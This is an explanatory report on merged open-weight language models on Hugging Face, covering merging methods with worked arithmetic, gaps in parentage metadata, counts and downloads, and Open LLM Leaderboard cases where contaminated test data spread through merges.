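# Merged open-weight models on public hubs: tracing their parents and checking their safety

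## What a merged model is and how it reaches a public hub

A merged model, or merge, is an AI model whose weights are computed from the weights of two or more existing models, usually without further training. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Even a small language model has several billion of them. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model, and publish the changed version. Merging is one of the least demanding ways to change a model, because it needs no training data and runs on an ordinary computer. People use it to combine, for example, the skills of a mathematics model and a conversation model. The public sites that host merges do not by default check which models went into a merge or whether it is safe to use.

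Every merge descends from one or more base models, which developers such as Meta or Alibaba pretrain on a very large body of text. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on new data, such as medical papers or examples of good conversation. Developers also use this later stage to add safeguards, which are behaviours trained into the weights that make the model decline harmful requests. Safeguards are stored in the same billions of numbers as the rest of the model, so any recalculation of those numbers can weaken them. A parent model is a model whose weights went directly into a merge or a fine-tune, and a model's lineage is the full chain of parents back to its base model or models.

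People exchange these models on public hubs, sites where anyone with an account can upload a model for others to download. The company Hugging Face runs the best-known one, the Hugging Face Hub. According to its *Models* documentation, the Hub keeps models in repositories. A repository is in effect a folder with a version history and a web page.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a model had only two weights, with values (1.0, 2.0) in the base model, (1.2, 1.9) in fine-tune A and (0.9, 2.4) in fine-tune B. Most merging methods are rules for computing two new weights from these numbers. A real merge applies the rule to billions of weights.

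Linear averaging takes a weighted mean at each position. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey from Tencent, write it as

θₘ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ, with α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1,

where θᵢ stands for all the weights of parent i, αᵢ for that parent's share and θₘ for the merge. With equal shares, A and B give (1.05, 2.15). The base model does not enter the calculation at all.

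If one thinks of each model as an arrow from the origin, a straight average comes out a little short, because the parents point in slightly different directions. A has length 2.247 and B 2.563, which makes 2.405 on average, while (1.05, 2.15) has length 2.393. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, travels between two parents along an arc instead:

slerp(A, B; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] · A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] · B

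Here Ω is the angle between the two arrows, and t runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). In the example, Ω is about 11.7 degrees. The halfway point is (1.056, 2.161), which has length 2.405. As the angle shrinks, SLERP approaches plain averaging. Practitioners usually apply SLERP to each layer's weights separately.

Task arithmetic works on what fine-tuning changed. A task vector is a fine-tune's weights minus the weights of its base model, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. For A it is (0.2, −0.1) and for B (−0.1, 0.4). The method adds scaled task vectors to the base:

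θₘ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

With both scales at 1, the result is (1.1, 2.3). With both at 0.5, it is (1.05, 2.15), the same as the equal average. A scale can also be negative, which subtracts the task vector. Song and Zheng describe this as a way to remove a behaviour such as toxicity, but the same formula can be used to remove a good behaviour.

A and B disagree about both weights: where one fine-tune raised a value, the other lowered it, and adding the task vectors lets the changes partly cancel. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, built a method around such conflicts. Its name abbreviates "trim, elect sign and merge":

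- Trim: in each task vector, keep the k per cent of entries with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero.
- Elect: at each position, add up the remaining entries from all parents and take the sign of the total.
- Merge: at each position, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign. Multiply that average by a scale λ and add it to the base, so that θₘ = θ₀ + λτₘ.

In the example, with no trimming and a scale of 1, the entries at the first weight are 0.2 and −0.1. Their total is positive, so only A's 0.2 counts. At the second weight the entries are −0.1 and 0.4. Their total is again positive, so only B's 0.4 counts. The merge is (1.2, 2.4), which has A's value at the first position and B's at the second, whereas averaging gave values between A's and B's.

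Across eleven fine-tunes, Yadav and colleagues found that a task vector trimmed to its top 20 per cent of entries performed about as well as the whole vector. On the language model T5-large, merging with TIES averaged 76.9 and merging with task arithmetic averaged 73.3, both below the 88.8 averaged by the separate fine-tunes, each tested on its own task.

DARE ("drop and rescale") thins task vectors at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry to zero with probability p and divide the survivors by 1 − p:

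τ̂ = 0 with probability p, and τ̂ = τ / (1 − p) otherwise

DARE divides the entries it keeps by 1 − p, which does not change the expected value of any entry, since (1 − p) · τ / (1 − p) = τ. It could drop 90 per cent of the entries, and in some models 99 per cent, with little loss. DARE prepares task vectors for another method, usually task arithmetic or TIES, to combine.

Suppose p is 0.5 in the example, and task arithmetic follows with both scales at 0.5. If the random drop removes A's second entry and B's first, the remaining entries double to 0.4 and 0.8, and the merge is (1.2, 2.4). If it removes the other two entries, the merge is (0.9, 1.9). Two people who use the same parents and settings therefore get different weights unless they also use the same random seed.

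Language models pass text through a stack of layers. A layer-stacking merge copies whole layers from the parents into a new stack, often with more layers than any parent, and does no arithmetic on the weights. Users call this "frankenmerging", and *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) names Goliath-120b as a popular example. Companies have also used the technique, including as the first step in making SOLAR-10.7B.

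### Why the parents normally share a base

Averaging two models' weights makes sense only if each weight is paired with one that serves the same function in the other model. This requires the models to have the same architecture (the same layers with the same dimensions), because otherwise some weights would have no counterpart.

Two models need more than the same architecture to be merged by averaging their weights, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. If a network has two hidden units with incoming weights 3 and −1, swapping the units along with their outgoing weights changes the incoming weights to −1 and 3 but leaves the network's function unchanged. Averaging the two versions makes both incoming weights 1, which gives a different function. According to Song and Zheng, a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements, and nothing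 makes separate pretraining runs produce matching ones. Fine-tunes of one base model keep the order that pretraining established, so their weights correspond.

Fine-tunes also stay close together, which limits the damage. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the equal average of two parents:

loss(average) − mean loss of the parents ≤ (C / 8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The constant C measures how sharply the loss, the error that training minimises, can curve. In the models Yu and colleagues examined, ordinary fine-tuning usually changed a weight by no more than 0.002. Continued pretraining changed weights by around 0.03, and DARE stopped working with changes that large.

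Researchers have methods for matching up the units of unrelated models before averaging them, but Goddard and colleagues observed in 2024 that these were less widely used than merging within a family. A merge that works therefore very probably has parents from one family, which shortens the list of possible parents for anyone trying to trace it.

### From a configuration file to a public page

The standard tool is mergekit, an open-source program that Charles Goddard wrote and the company Arcee maintains. It is still in active use, and the software index *awesome-llama* from ecosyste.ms lists a new release in October 2026. According to Arcee's *mergekit* page, a merge can run entirely on a CPU. Goddard and colleagues describe a web version in which the user supplies a configuration file and a name for the new repository, then clicks a button.

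The configuration file is a short text that contains the whole recipe, including the merge method, the parents (as whole models or as slices of layers), the method's parameters and the numerical precision. The file for *llama-3-base-instruct-slerp*, a merge on the Hub, is typical. It combines all 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3 8B with those of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version that Meta trained to follow instructions. The method is SLERP, and t varies with depth. It follows the sequence 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 1 in the attention parts of the layers and 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0 in the feed-forward parts, and mergekit stretches each sequence over the whole stack. Everywhere else t is 0.5. The configuration of mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-vlrddld* has the same numbers, though its parents are two quite different Llama 3 fine-tunes, so at least some authors seem to copy a recipe and change the model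 names.

In a SLERP configuration file, the base_model key only marks the parent at which t equals 0. In *llama-3-base-instruct-slerp*, that parent is the Instruct model, which is itself a fine-tune. The base_model field on a Hub page is separate and is described below. Neither the key nor the field necessarily names the family's pretrained base model.

A single command runs the merge and puts the result in a folder. Authors then upload files like those in mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*. That repository takes up 16.1 gigabytes, nearly all of it in two weight files. It also contains a 433-byte copy of the configuration file and a 1.13-kilobyte model card.

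A model card is the descriptive page that accompanies a model on a hub. As Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation explains, it is a text file named README.md with a block of structured metadata at the top. Three kinds of metadata matter most for a merge:

- Tags are free labels that users can search by.
- The licence tag names the terms on which the uploader offers the model.
- The base_model field names the model's parents, one for a fine-tune and a list for a merge. The Hub displays them on the model's page, lets users search for a parent's descendants, and infers whether the relation is a merge, a fine-tune or something else, unless the uploader states it.

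Mergekit drafts the model card. In the Goddard (2024) version of the code, the draft's metadata contains a base_model list, the tags "mergekit" and "merge", and the name of the software library that loads the model. The text below the metadata gives the merge method, the parents and the complete configuration. The draft has no licence tag, and the base_model list can be incomplete, because the code adds only parents that it recognises as Hub repositories. If someone merges in two stages and loads the intermediate model from a local folder, the metadata omits that parent. The text still includes the folder's name, but other people can learn little from it.

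Arcee tells users that they may edit the draft, rewrite it or upload it unchanged. The card of *llama-3-base-instruct-slerp* differs from the tool's draft in two ways. It has no base_model field, so a search of that field will miss its parents, although readers can find both in the card's tags and in links in the text. It also has a tag for the permissive open-source licence "apache-2.0", although Meta released both parents under its own licence.

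An uploader may leave out all of these descriptions. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a chapter of its online course, describes cards as "not a requirement when publishing models", and without a card there is no place for the metadata. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* marks the base_model entry within a card as optional. The uploader can also omit the copy of the configuration file, because the model runs without it. Finding out how many merges lack a usable record of their parents would require counts across the whole Hub.

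Other people can add missing base model metadata later if the uploader agrees. In *Add base model metadata to model card*, thesunday proposed the missing entry for another user's merge, writing that "it would be nice to trace the genealogy of merged models", and the change was accepted.

Many users run a quantized copy instead of the original upload. The copy stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A release checklist in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends putting such copies in a separate repository, with a link back through the base_model field. The copy then names the merge as its parent, so a reader who wants the merge's own parents has to follow another link from the merge's page, if one exists.

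### What went into a merge, and how it behaves

Someone auditing a merge can learn from a complete and accurate base_model list which models went into it, but not how it behaves in use. Goddard and colleagues merged two parents, Llama 2 7B Chat and the medical model Meditron 7B, in four ways and tested the results. The scores are percentages of correct answers on questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), a second set of medical questions (MedMCQA) and a general knowledge test (MMLU).

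| Model | USMLE | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat (parent) | 35.90 | 35.45 | 46.37 |
| Meditron 7B (parent) | 38.40 | 24.07 | 33.06 |
| Linear average | 39.10 | 36.65 | 48.44 |
| SLERP | 39.20 | 36.91 | 47.97 |
| TIES | 38.73 | 32.27 | 45.03 |
| DARE with TIES | 36.37 | 27.56 | 41.17 |

On MedMCQA, the four merges differ by up to nine points. Two of them beat both parents on every test here, but the DARE merge scores below Meditron on the licensing exam, despite the paper's remark that all the merges outperform Meditron on medical benchmarks. The table has only one merge per method, each with its own settings, so the differences may come from the settings as much as from the formulas. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor, because a list of parents includes neither the formula nor the settings. In the two-weight example, nine parts A to one part B gives (1.17,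 1.95) and one part A to nine parts B gives (0.93, 2.35), but the base_model field would be identical for both.

An auditor with the full configuration and the random seed could reproduce the weights exactly, but would still have to run the model to learn what it does. Song and Zheng conclude that a complete theory of which abilities survive a merge "remains elusive", and experience doesn't predict this well either. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested six methods on fine-tunes with overlapping or conflicting aims, the sort of mixture found on a hub. They used four open-weight models, twelve fine-tunes of each, and sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably brought gains. Most of the newer methods, including those designed to reduce interference, typically did little better than the base model. These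 benchmarks test ability, so separate experiments are needed to find out whether a parent's safeguards survive.

Testing a model's behaviour does not reveal its parents. The network with its two units swapped had different weights from the original but gave the same output for every input. In a more ordinary case, a merge that refuses every harmful request in a test may descend from any of many models that do the same, including one whose licence forbids the auditor's intended use. Even the weights are ambiguous without candidate parents to compare them with. Both TIES and one lucky draw of DARE produced the values (1.2, 2.4), and (1.05, 2.15) is the midpoint of A and B but also of (1.0, 2.1) and (1.1, 2.2).

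## Counts of merged models and of missing parentage on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face Hub held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing where models come from. The number of merges among them is much less certain, because counts depend on tags and parent lists that uploaders supply voluntarily.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found 2,669,509 repositories in the Hub's full public list on 28 February 2026. About 734,000 of them were less than six months old, so people were adding at least 4,000 a day. Because the study was about popularity, it excluded the new repositories and then those smaller than about 300 megabytes, many of which had no model files. The size limit removed half of the older repositories, probably including some adapters, which are sets of extra weights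 that users load on top of a full model. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909, or 7 per cent, had two or more likes. A merge of ordinary size easily passes the size limit, but a study of this kind leaves out a hobbyist's merge with one like.

### From family trees to a graph

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped how the Hub's models descend from one another. They downloaded the metadata and model cards of 1.86 million models and built family trees from the metadata tags that link a model to its parent. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 models in five generations. IBM's base model has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies, and only two of the fine-tunes have children.

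Laufer and colleagues' dataset contains 191,072 fine-tuning links. They describe merges as "considerably more rare" than other derivatives, but their paper doesn't give a number. The dataset is public, so others could count its merge links. They also used it to track how licences change between parent and child models and how model cards shrink over the generations.

In a tree, each model has at most one parent and therefore only one path back to the root. A merge has at least two parents and several such paths, so the structure becomes a directed acyclic graph, in which every link points from parent to child and no model can be its own ancestor. A merge whose parents are both merges of two models can have four grandparents, and five generations of such merging allow up to 32 ancestors in the earliest generation.

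A simple equation gives the number of links:

links = models − roots + Σ (kᵢ − 1)

Roots are models without a parent, kᵢ is the number of parents of merge i, and the sum runs over all merges. Without merges the sum is zero, because every model except a root has exactly one link to a parent. Each two-parent merge adds one extra link. A surplus of links therefore measures merging in principle, but only if the graph contains only models. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) builds a graph with 402,654 nodes and 462,524 links, but its nodes include datasets as well as models. A model trained on three datasets has several incoming links without being a merge, so the surplus in this graph cannot be used to count merges.

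Many standard measurements work only on trees, in which each model has at most one parent. Laufer and colleagues left merges out when they compared the metadata of related models. When they measured the depth and shape of families, they kept only the first parent listed for each merge, which may be the one that contributed least.

Laufer and colleagues also suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all models on the Hub could end up in a single connected family. Merges made by averaging seem unlikely to connect separate families, because their parents normally share a base model and so already belong to the same family.

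A deleted parent leaves a gap in the graph. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) identified 33,870 source models, of which 1,612, nearly 5 per cent, no longer existed on the Hub. The most prominent was the company Runway's copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its removal left 3,038 broken references, and the researchers could restore the missing entry and its links by hand because the descendants still named it and the model was famous. If a merge's deleted parent is an obscure fine-tune, the merge's page may still show its name, but the page that named the fine-tune's own parent is gone. That line of the merge's ancestry then stops at the fine-tune, while the other may still lead back to a base model.

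### How many models name no parent

Horwitz and colleagues built a graph called the Model Atlas from a dataset of 1.3 million models, drawing a link wherever one model's base_model field listed another. In their summary, "over 60%" of the Atlas is unknown, mainly because uploaders do not say which model they started from. Bin Adil and Aamir cite this as a finding that more than 60 per cent of the Hub's models have no documented parents.

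The data suggest that a higher share of models had no listed parent. When Horwitz and colleagues removed every model with neither a parent nor a child, about 400,000 of the 1.3 million were left, or 31 per cent. Some of those remained only because they were listed as parents of other models. Fewer than 31 per cent therefore had a listed parent, and around 70 per cent did not.

Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool on the Hub, shows an undated count of 334,360 models with base model information and 554,623 (62 per cent) without it. The count covers fewer than 900,000 models, so it is either older than the Atlas or partial, and its percentage may differ from the Atlas's.

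Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67.04 per cent of models. The remaining third therefore had no base_model entry, and could enter a family only if someone else named them as a parent. This helps explain why missing cards were mostly found among models with no known relatives.

An empty parent field is sometimes correct. The data for *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) list no parent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta pretrained from scratch. They also list none for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although its name indicates a Qwen parent and it had about two million downloads by March 2025. Because a count of empty fields includes both kinds of model, the 70 per cent is an upper limit on neglect by uploaders, and nobody can tell from the field alone how much lower the true figure is.

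Completed entries can also be misleading. The same data list CogView4-6B, an image generator, as a fine-tune of the language model GLM-4-9B. Ordinary fine-tuning does not turn a language model with 9 billion weights into an image generator with 6 billion. The uploader probably meant that the image generator uses the language model as a component. Horwitz and colleagues also found models wrongly labeled "quantized" and quantized copies that lacked the label.

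Merges may be better documented than other models. Horwitz and colleagues found that many are made with a few popular tools that typically list the parents in the model card, as mergekit does. But this evidence covers only merges that are recognisable as merges. If an author deletes the model card the tool generated and uploads only the weights, the merge looks like any other undocumented model, so it isn't counted as a poorly documented merge.

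### What an untagged merge does to a count

Suppose A and B are fine-tunes of base model P, M is a merge of A and B, and Q is a quantized copy of M. In the table, a model with two listed parents counts as a merge, and a model with one counts as a fine-tune. Q has one listed parent but doesn't count as a fine-tune, because it is labeled as a quantized copy.

| State of the record | Merges | Fine-tunes | Models without a parent | Known descendants of P |
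|---|---|---|---|---|
| M lists A and B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| M lists only A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| M lists no parent | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B deleted and its link dropped | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If M lists only A, it is counted as a fine-tune, and B seems to have no descendants. If M lists no parent, it looks like a new base model with its own quantized copy. Researchers would then count two families instead of one, and their count of P's descendants would be two too low, even though Q's record is complete.

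A search for the "merge" tag misses merges that list both parents but lack the tag, which a count of parent lists would include. The search does find *llama-3-base-instruct-slerp*, which the count misses because the model's card has tags but no base_model field. Tags can also go missing by accident. In *Add merge tag*, ThiloteE asked one merge's creator to add the tag, complaining of "having to filter out models like yours" on a leaderboard. The reply was that the tags had been there before and that its writer had "no idea what happened to them".

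Nearly all of these faults make merges look rarer than they are. If a search found 10,000 merges and one merge in five had gone unrecorded, the true number would be 12,500. If merges went unrecorded as often as the Atlas suggests for models in general, it would be over 33,000. A count of parent lists can occasionally include models that aren't merges, since an uploader who joins two components, such as an image encoder and a language model, may list both as parents without having averaged any weights. Merges are probably still rarer than fine-tunes, as Laufer and colleagues found. They would outnumber fine-tunes only if uploaders left merges unrecorded far more often, and merging tools make that less likely by drafting the model card.

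The choice of counting rule can matter as much as the gaps in the records. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag was included. In August, another Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that month. The daily rate adds up to about 30,000 over the five months, so 113,000 and 151,448 look like results of similar rules at different dates. The larger figures must use wider definitions.

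Counts made with a consistent rule can show a trend, but only in what uploaders declare. Laufer and colleagues warn that reporting changes whenever Hugging Face alters the fields it offers or the text it generates automatically. Similarly, if a new version of a merging tool added an extra tag, the number of tagged merges would jump even if no one merged more models.

### Downloads of derived models

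Repository counts give an unused merge the same weight as one with a million users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) instead used Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. Any merges among the excluded million or so models were therefore rarely downloaded from the Hub.

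Longpre and colleagues also took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, and hired annotators to fill in details often missing from the metadata, including which models each was derived from. These models accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Hugging Face's report of March 2026 attributes the same share to just 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of the Hub, which seems to be a misreading of the weekly sample. Downloads are heavily concentrated either way, but in the paper that share is spread across more than ten times as many models.

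Much of this traffic goes to people who adapt other developers' models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that distributes quantized copies, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek and 4.6 per cent for Qwen's own account. Horwitz and colleagues also found that, for half of the models with any children, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. A merge with few downloads of its own may therefore reach many people through quantized copies in other accounts, provided that the copies link back to it.

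Studies differ in how they count the downloads of derived models. Longpre and colleagues assign downloads to the account that uploaded the model in some analyses, and to the original base model in others. The Atlas adds the downloads of all descendants to those of each model. If A and B have 100 downloads each and their merge M has 50, A and B each get a total of 150. Adding those totals gives 300, although the three models have only 250 downloads, because M's downloads are counted twice. Splitting M's downloads equally between A and B would avoid the double counting, but they may have contributed unequally to M.

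Download counts are also a weak measure of use. Automated downloads can inflate them. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running language models, which fetches the small model OPT-125M whenever its developers test the software. To limit such effects, many of their analyses count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Download counts can also understate use, since a company can download a merge once and serve it to thousands of customers. The logs don't record what those customers asked or what the model answered, and uploaders choose whether to add a tag such as "uncensored", just as they choose whether to list a model's parents.

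## The Open LLM Leaderboard record of merges, leaked test data and flagged models

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight language models, from 2023 to 2025. Users argued in public discussion threads about which models deserved their ranks, and the threads show how hard it was to find out what had gone into a highly ranked merge.

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a post introducing the leaderboard's second version, says the project began with a team that had failed to reproduce the scores other developers published. The team built a site that gave every model the same questions in the same order. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the site ran a testing program made by the non-profit EleutherAI. Users submitted models, and Hugging Face tested them on spare capacity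 in its computing cluster. More than two million people visited the site in ten months.

The leaderboard's first version ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), ARC (school science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Winogrande (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun). The questions and answers were public, so test questions could end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it raises scores without improving ability. A leak that added 12 points on GSM8K alone would raise a model's overall score by 2 points.

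### Why merging paid

People who could not afford to train a model could still merge two that already ranked well. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, ajibawa-2023 complained that whenever people put effort into a full fine-tune, someone soon merged the result with other models and took the top places. Another participant, Phil337, described authors releasing versions 1, 2 and 3 within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point. A high rank was valuable because people used the leaderboard to discover new models, as a third participant noted.

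Merge authors also used the ranking to choose parents. Maxime Labonne, who writes widely read tutorials on merging, automated the choice with a program called AutoMerger. According to *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, the program drew two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them with fixed settings, using SLERP with probability 0.4 or DARE with TIES with probability 0.6. Of the 110 AutoMerger models in the analysis, at least 47 had one of the same five models as a parent. The most used of the five, StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, is also a merge, judging by its name. Anything that raised a model's score, including leaked test questions, made it more likely to become a parent.

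AutoMerger produced YamshadowExperiment28-7B, which became the best 7-billion-parameter model on the leaderboard and outscored much larger models, including Cohere's Command R+. In *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard*, Labonne reported that the model seemed no smarter than other successful merges and failed several mathematical and reasoning problems. He suspected that it overfitted the leaderboard, which he thought unsurprising "when you randomly merge 156 models".

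This kind of overfitting can happen without leaked questions. Suppose 156 merges are equally able, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The top scorer will on average land about 1.3 points above its true level, because the expected maximum of 156 normal draws is about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the next parents from the top scorers repeats the selection. Such attempts also came from many sources besides AutoMerger. For example, *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2*, a SLERP merge of "top 7B models", belongs to a collection of 1,292 experimental merges, according to its page.

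### The Marcoroni chain

In early 2024, after the maintainers had acted against several 7B models with suspiciously high scores, the user rishiraj argued that they had missed an important model. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, rishiraj traced a line of merges through Marcoroni-7B-v3, and other participants extended it.

The line starts with una-cybertron-7b-v2, a model by the user fblgit. Another user merged a version of it into MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling. AIDC-ai-business then trained that merge with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and published the result as Marcoroni-7B-v3. Labonne merged Marcoroni with Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, a merge by EmbeddedLLM, to make Marcoro14-7B-slerp. The company Argilla fine-tuned Marcoro14, and Labonne merged Argilla's version with UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1, another fblgit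 model, to make Beagle14-7B.

| Model | Parents named in the threads | Evidence of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| una-cybertron-7b-v2 | None | Suspected, because the maintainers had flagged version 3 and users believed the two versions shared a dataset |
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | una-cybertron-7b-v2 and others | Suspected from its parent |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | Suspected from its parent, and separately of containing GSM8K questions |
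| Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | None | One participant listed it as a source but gave no grounds |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | Inferred from its parents, and accepted by its author |
| Beagle14-7B | Argilla's fine-tune of Marcoro14 and UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 | Inferred from its parents, and accepted by its author |

The evidence for the models' descent is much stronger than the evidence for contamination. Labonne knew which models he had merged, and nobody in the thread disputed the links. The claim that Marcoroni had learned test questions rested on its own ancestry and on suspicions from another discussion. One participant corrected rishiraj, noting that the maintainers had flagged only version 3 of una-cybertron, and warned him to be "careful making accusations". Another called Beagle14 "definitely contaminated", but the reasons offered all concerned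 its ancestors, and the thread contains no test of Marcoroni on fresh questions.

By then AIDC-ai-business's model, Marcoroni, had been deleted from the Hub. The deletion proves little, though some users took it as a sign of guilt. The lack of a flag on Marcoroni also proves little, because the maintainers did not usually flag deleted models. After the deletion, only someone who had kept a copy could compare weights to test whether Marcoroni was really a parent of Marcoro14.

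Labonne wrote that all of these models, including his own, should be flagged, and that he was "embarrassed" to have "inadvertently spread contaminated models". He had begun rebuilding what he called his merge pyramid on healthier foundations. His statement is good evidence that he acted unknowingly and found the case convincing, but he had no special access to Marcoroni's training data.

Hugging Face later confirmed part of the suspicion, writing in its post on the leaderboard's second version that some fine-tuning datasets had included GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Participants in the thread named the preference dataset UltraFeedback as one source of leaked questions, and also suspected models by Intel and by Hugging Face itself. A developer could therefore contaminate a model just by training it on a popular dataset.

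A case record like this can show that a suspect model became an ancestor of many others before anyone checked it. Of thirteen insufficiently tagged models that a volunteer listed in adamo1139's *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, five traced back to Marcoroni-7B-v3. One of the five, supermario-v2, had both Marcoroni and Marcoroni's own parent, MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, among its parents. Users investigated the models that looked suspicious, so the record cannot show what share of all merges was contaminated. It also cannot show how many points a leak added to a model's score, which would take a controlled comparison, such as building the same merge with a clean parent in Marcoroni's place or testing Marcoro14 on new questions of equal difficulty.

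### Cheating and inheritance

A clearer case of contamination involved Winogrande. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, asked the maintainers to flag Turdus, whose author had described it as a "less contaminated version". Karpe then listed merges that used Turdus or a related model, Garrulus. One of these merges had already been used in another merge. At the time, every 7B model with a higher average than Labonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated, and Karpe thanked their authors for being open about it. The maintainers flagged the models he listed.

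The author's admission establishes the contamination, and the merge authors' own lists of parents show how it spread. Neither was concealed. The lists don't record what the merge authors knew, so some may have overlooked the warning about Turdus, and others may have read it and merged the model anyway.

A merged model can retain what its parents learned from leaked test questions. If training on those questions changed one parent's weights by c and the other parent is clean, an equal average keeps c/2. If both parents inherited the same change, the average keeps all of c. These fractions are only a rough guide, because memory of test answers need not shrink in proportion to the weight change. The model slerp-test-turdus-beagle appears to be a merge of Turdus and a Beagle model, both descended from Marcoroni, so neither parent would have diluted a change that both inherited from it. A merge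 can also combine leaks on different benchmarks, one from each parent.

Phil337 thought some authors contaminated their models deliberately to reach first place, which is plausible, but the threads contain little proof. The volunteer adamo1139 suspected there were contaminated merges "in hiding". He pointed to WestLake-7B-v2, whose author called its data proprietary and dismissed questions about it, and to WestSeverus-7B-DPO, whose model card was an empty template. A secretive author might equally have been protecting a good dataset. Either way, the system gave authors a reason to stay quiet, because those who had merged Turdus were harder to catch if they deleted its name.

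### Whether the gains were real

Some merge authors replied that the higher scores reflected better models. In rishiraj's thread, fblgit argued that "a bunch of samples" from GSM8K could not add two whole points on ARC, and that flagging models over those samples would remove the top 50 models of that size along with real progress. Labonne agreed that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were bad benchmarks, and added that the current merges also seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models.

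Turdus's results give fblgit's argument some support. Its author's figures, quoted by Karpe, put its scores on the five benchmarks other than Winogrande only 0.2 per cent above its parent's, so a leak on one benchmark barely changed its other scores. The argument still depends on no ARC data having leaked, and a large gain on ARC could also come from training data that resembled its questions.

Hitit and colleagues tested more systematically whether merging public fine-tunes produces better models. Their study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, used two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Each model had twelve fine-tunes, including medical, financial, mathematical and uncensored ones. The researchers drew 15 random subsets each of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, and also merged all twelve. They used the same subsets for every merging method.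 The study used sixteen benchmarks, several of which the leaderboard had also used.

The table shows results for three methods, averaged over the four starting models. Each cell gives the number of merges that beat the starting model, followed by the mean change in accuracy in percentage points. Model Stock averages the fine-tunes and then moves the result towards the starting model, moving it further the more the fine-tunes differ from one another.

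| Fine-tunes merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | Model Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49%, −0.02 | 78%, +0.11 | 53%, +0.02 |
| 4 | 88%, +0.50 | 85%, +0.14 | 77%, +0.06 |
| 8 | 100%, +0.87 | 85%, +0.17 | 82%, +0.10 |
| 12 | 100%, +1.02 | 75%, +0.13 | 100%, +0.13 |

Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat the model they came from, and on average they were 1.11 points worse. Merging many of them by task arithmetic therefore produced a better model than the typical fine-tune that went into it. Merging two was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Two of the newer methods, Iso-C and TSV-Merge, lost 5.36 and 2.36 points when merging all twelve fine-tunes.

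The paper also finds that task arithmetic usually beats the best single fine-tune, but this comparison looks unreliable. For Qwen3 4B, nine of the twelve fine-tunes score higher than the one the paper uses as the best, so the merges' advantage over the strongest fine-tune must be smaller than the paper reports. For Llama 3.1 8B, merges of four or more models never beat the best fine-tune, even on the paper's figures.

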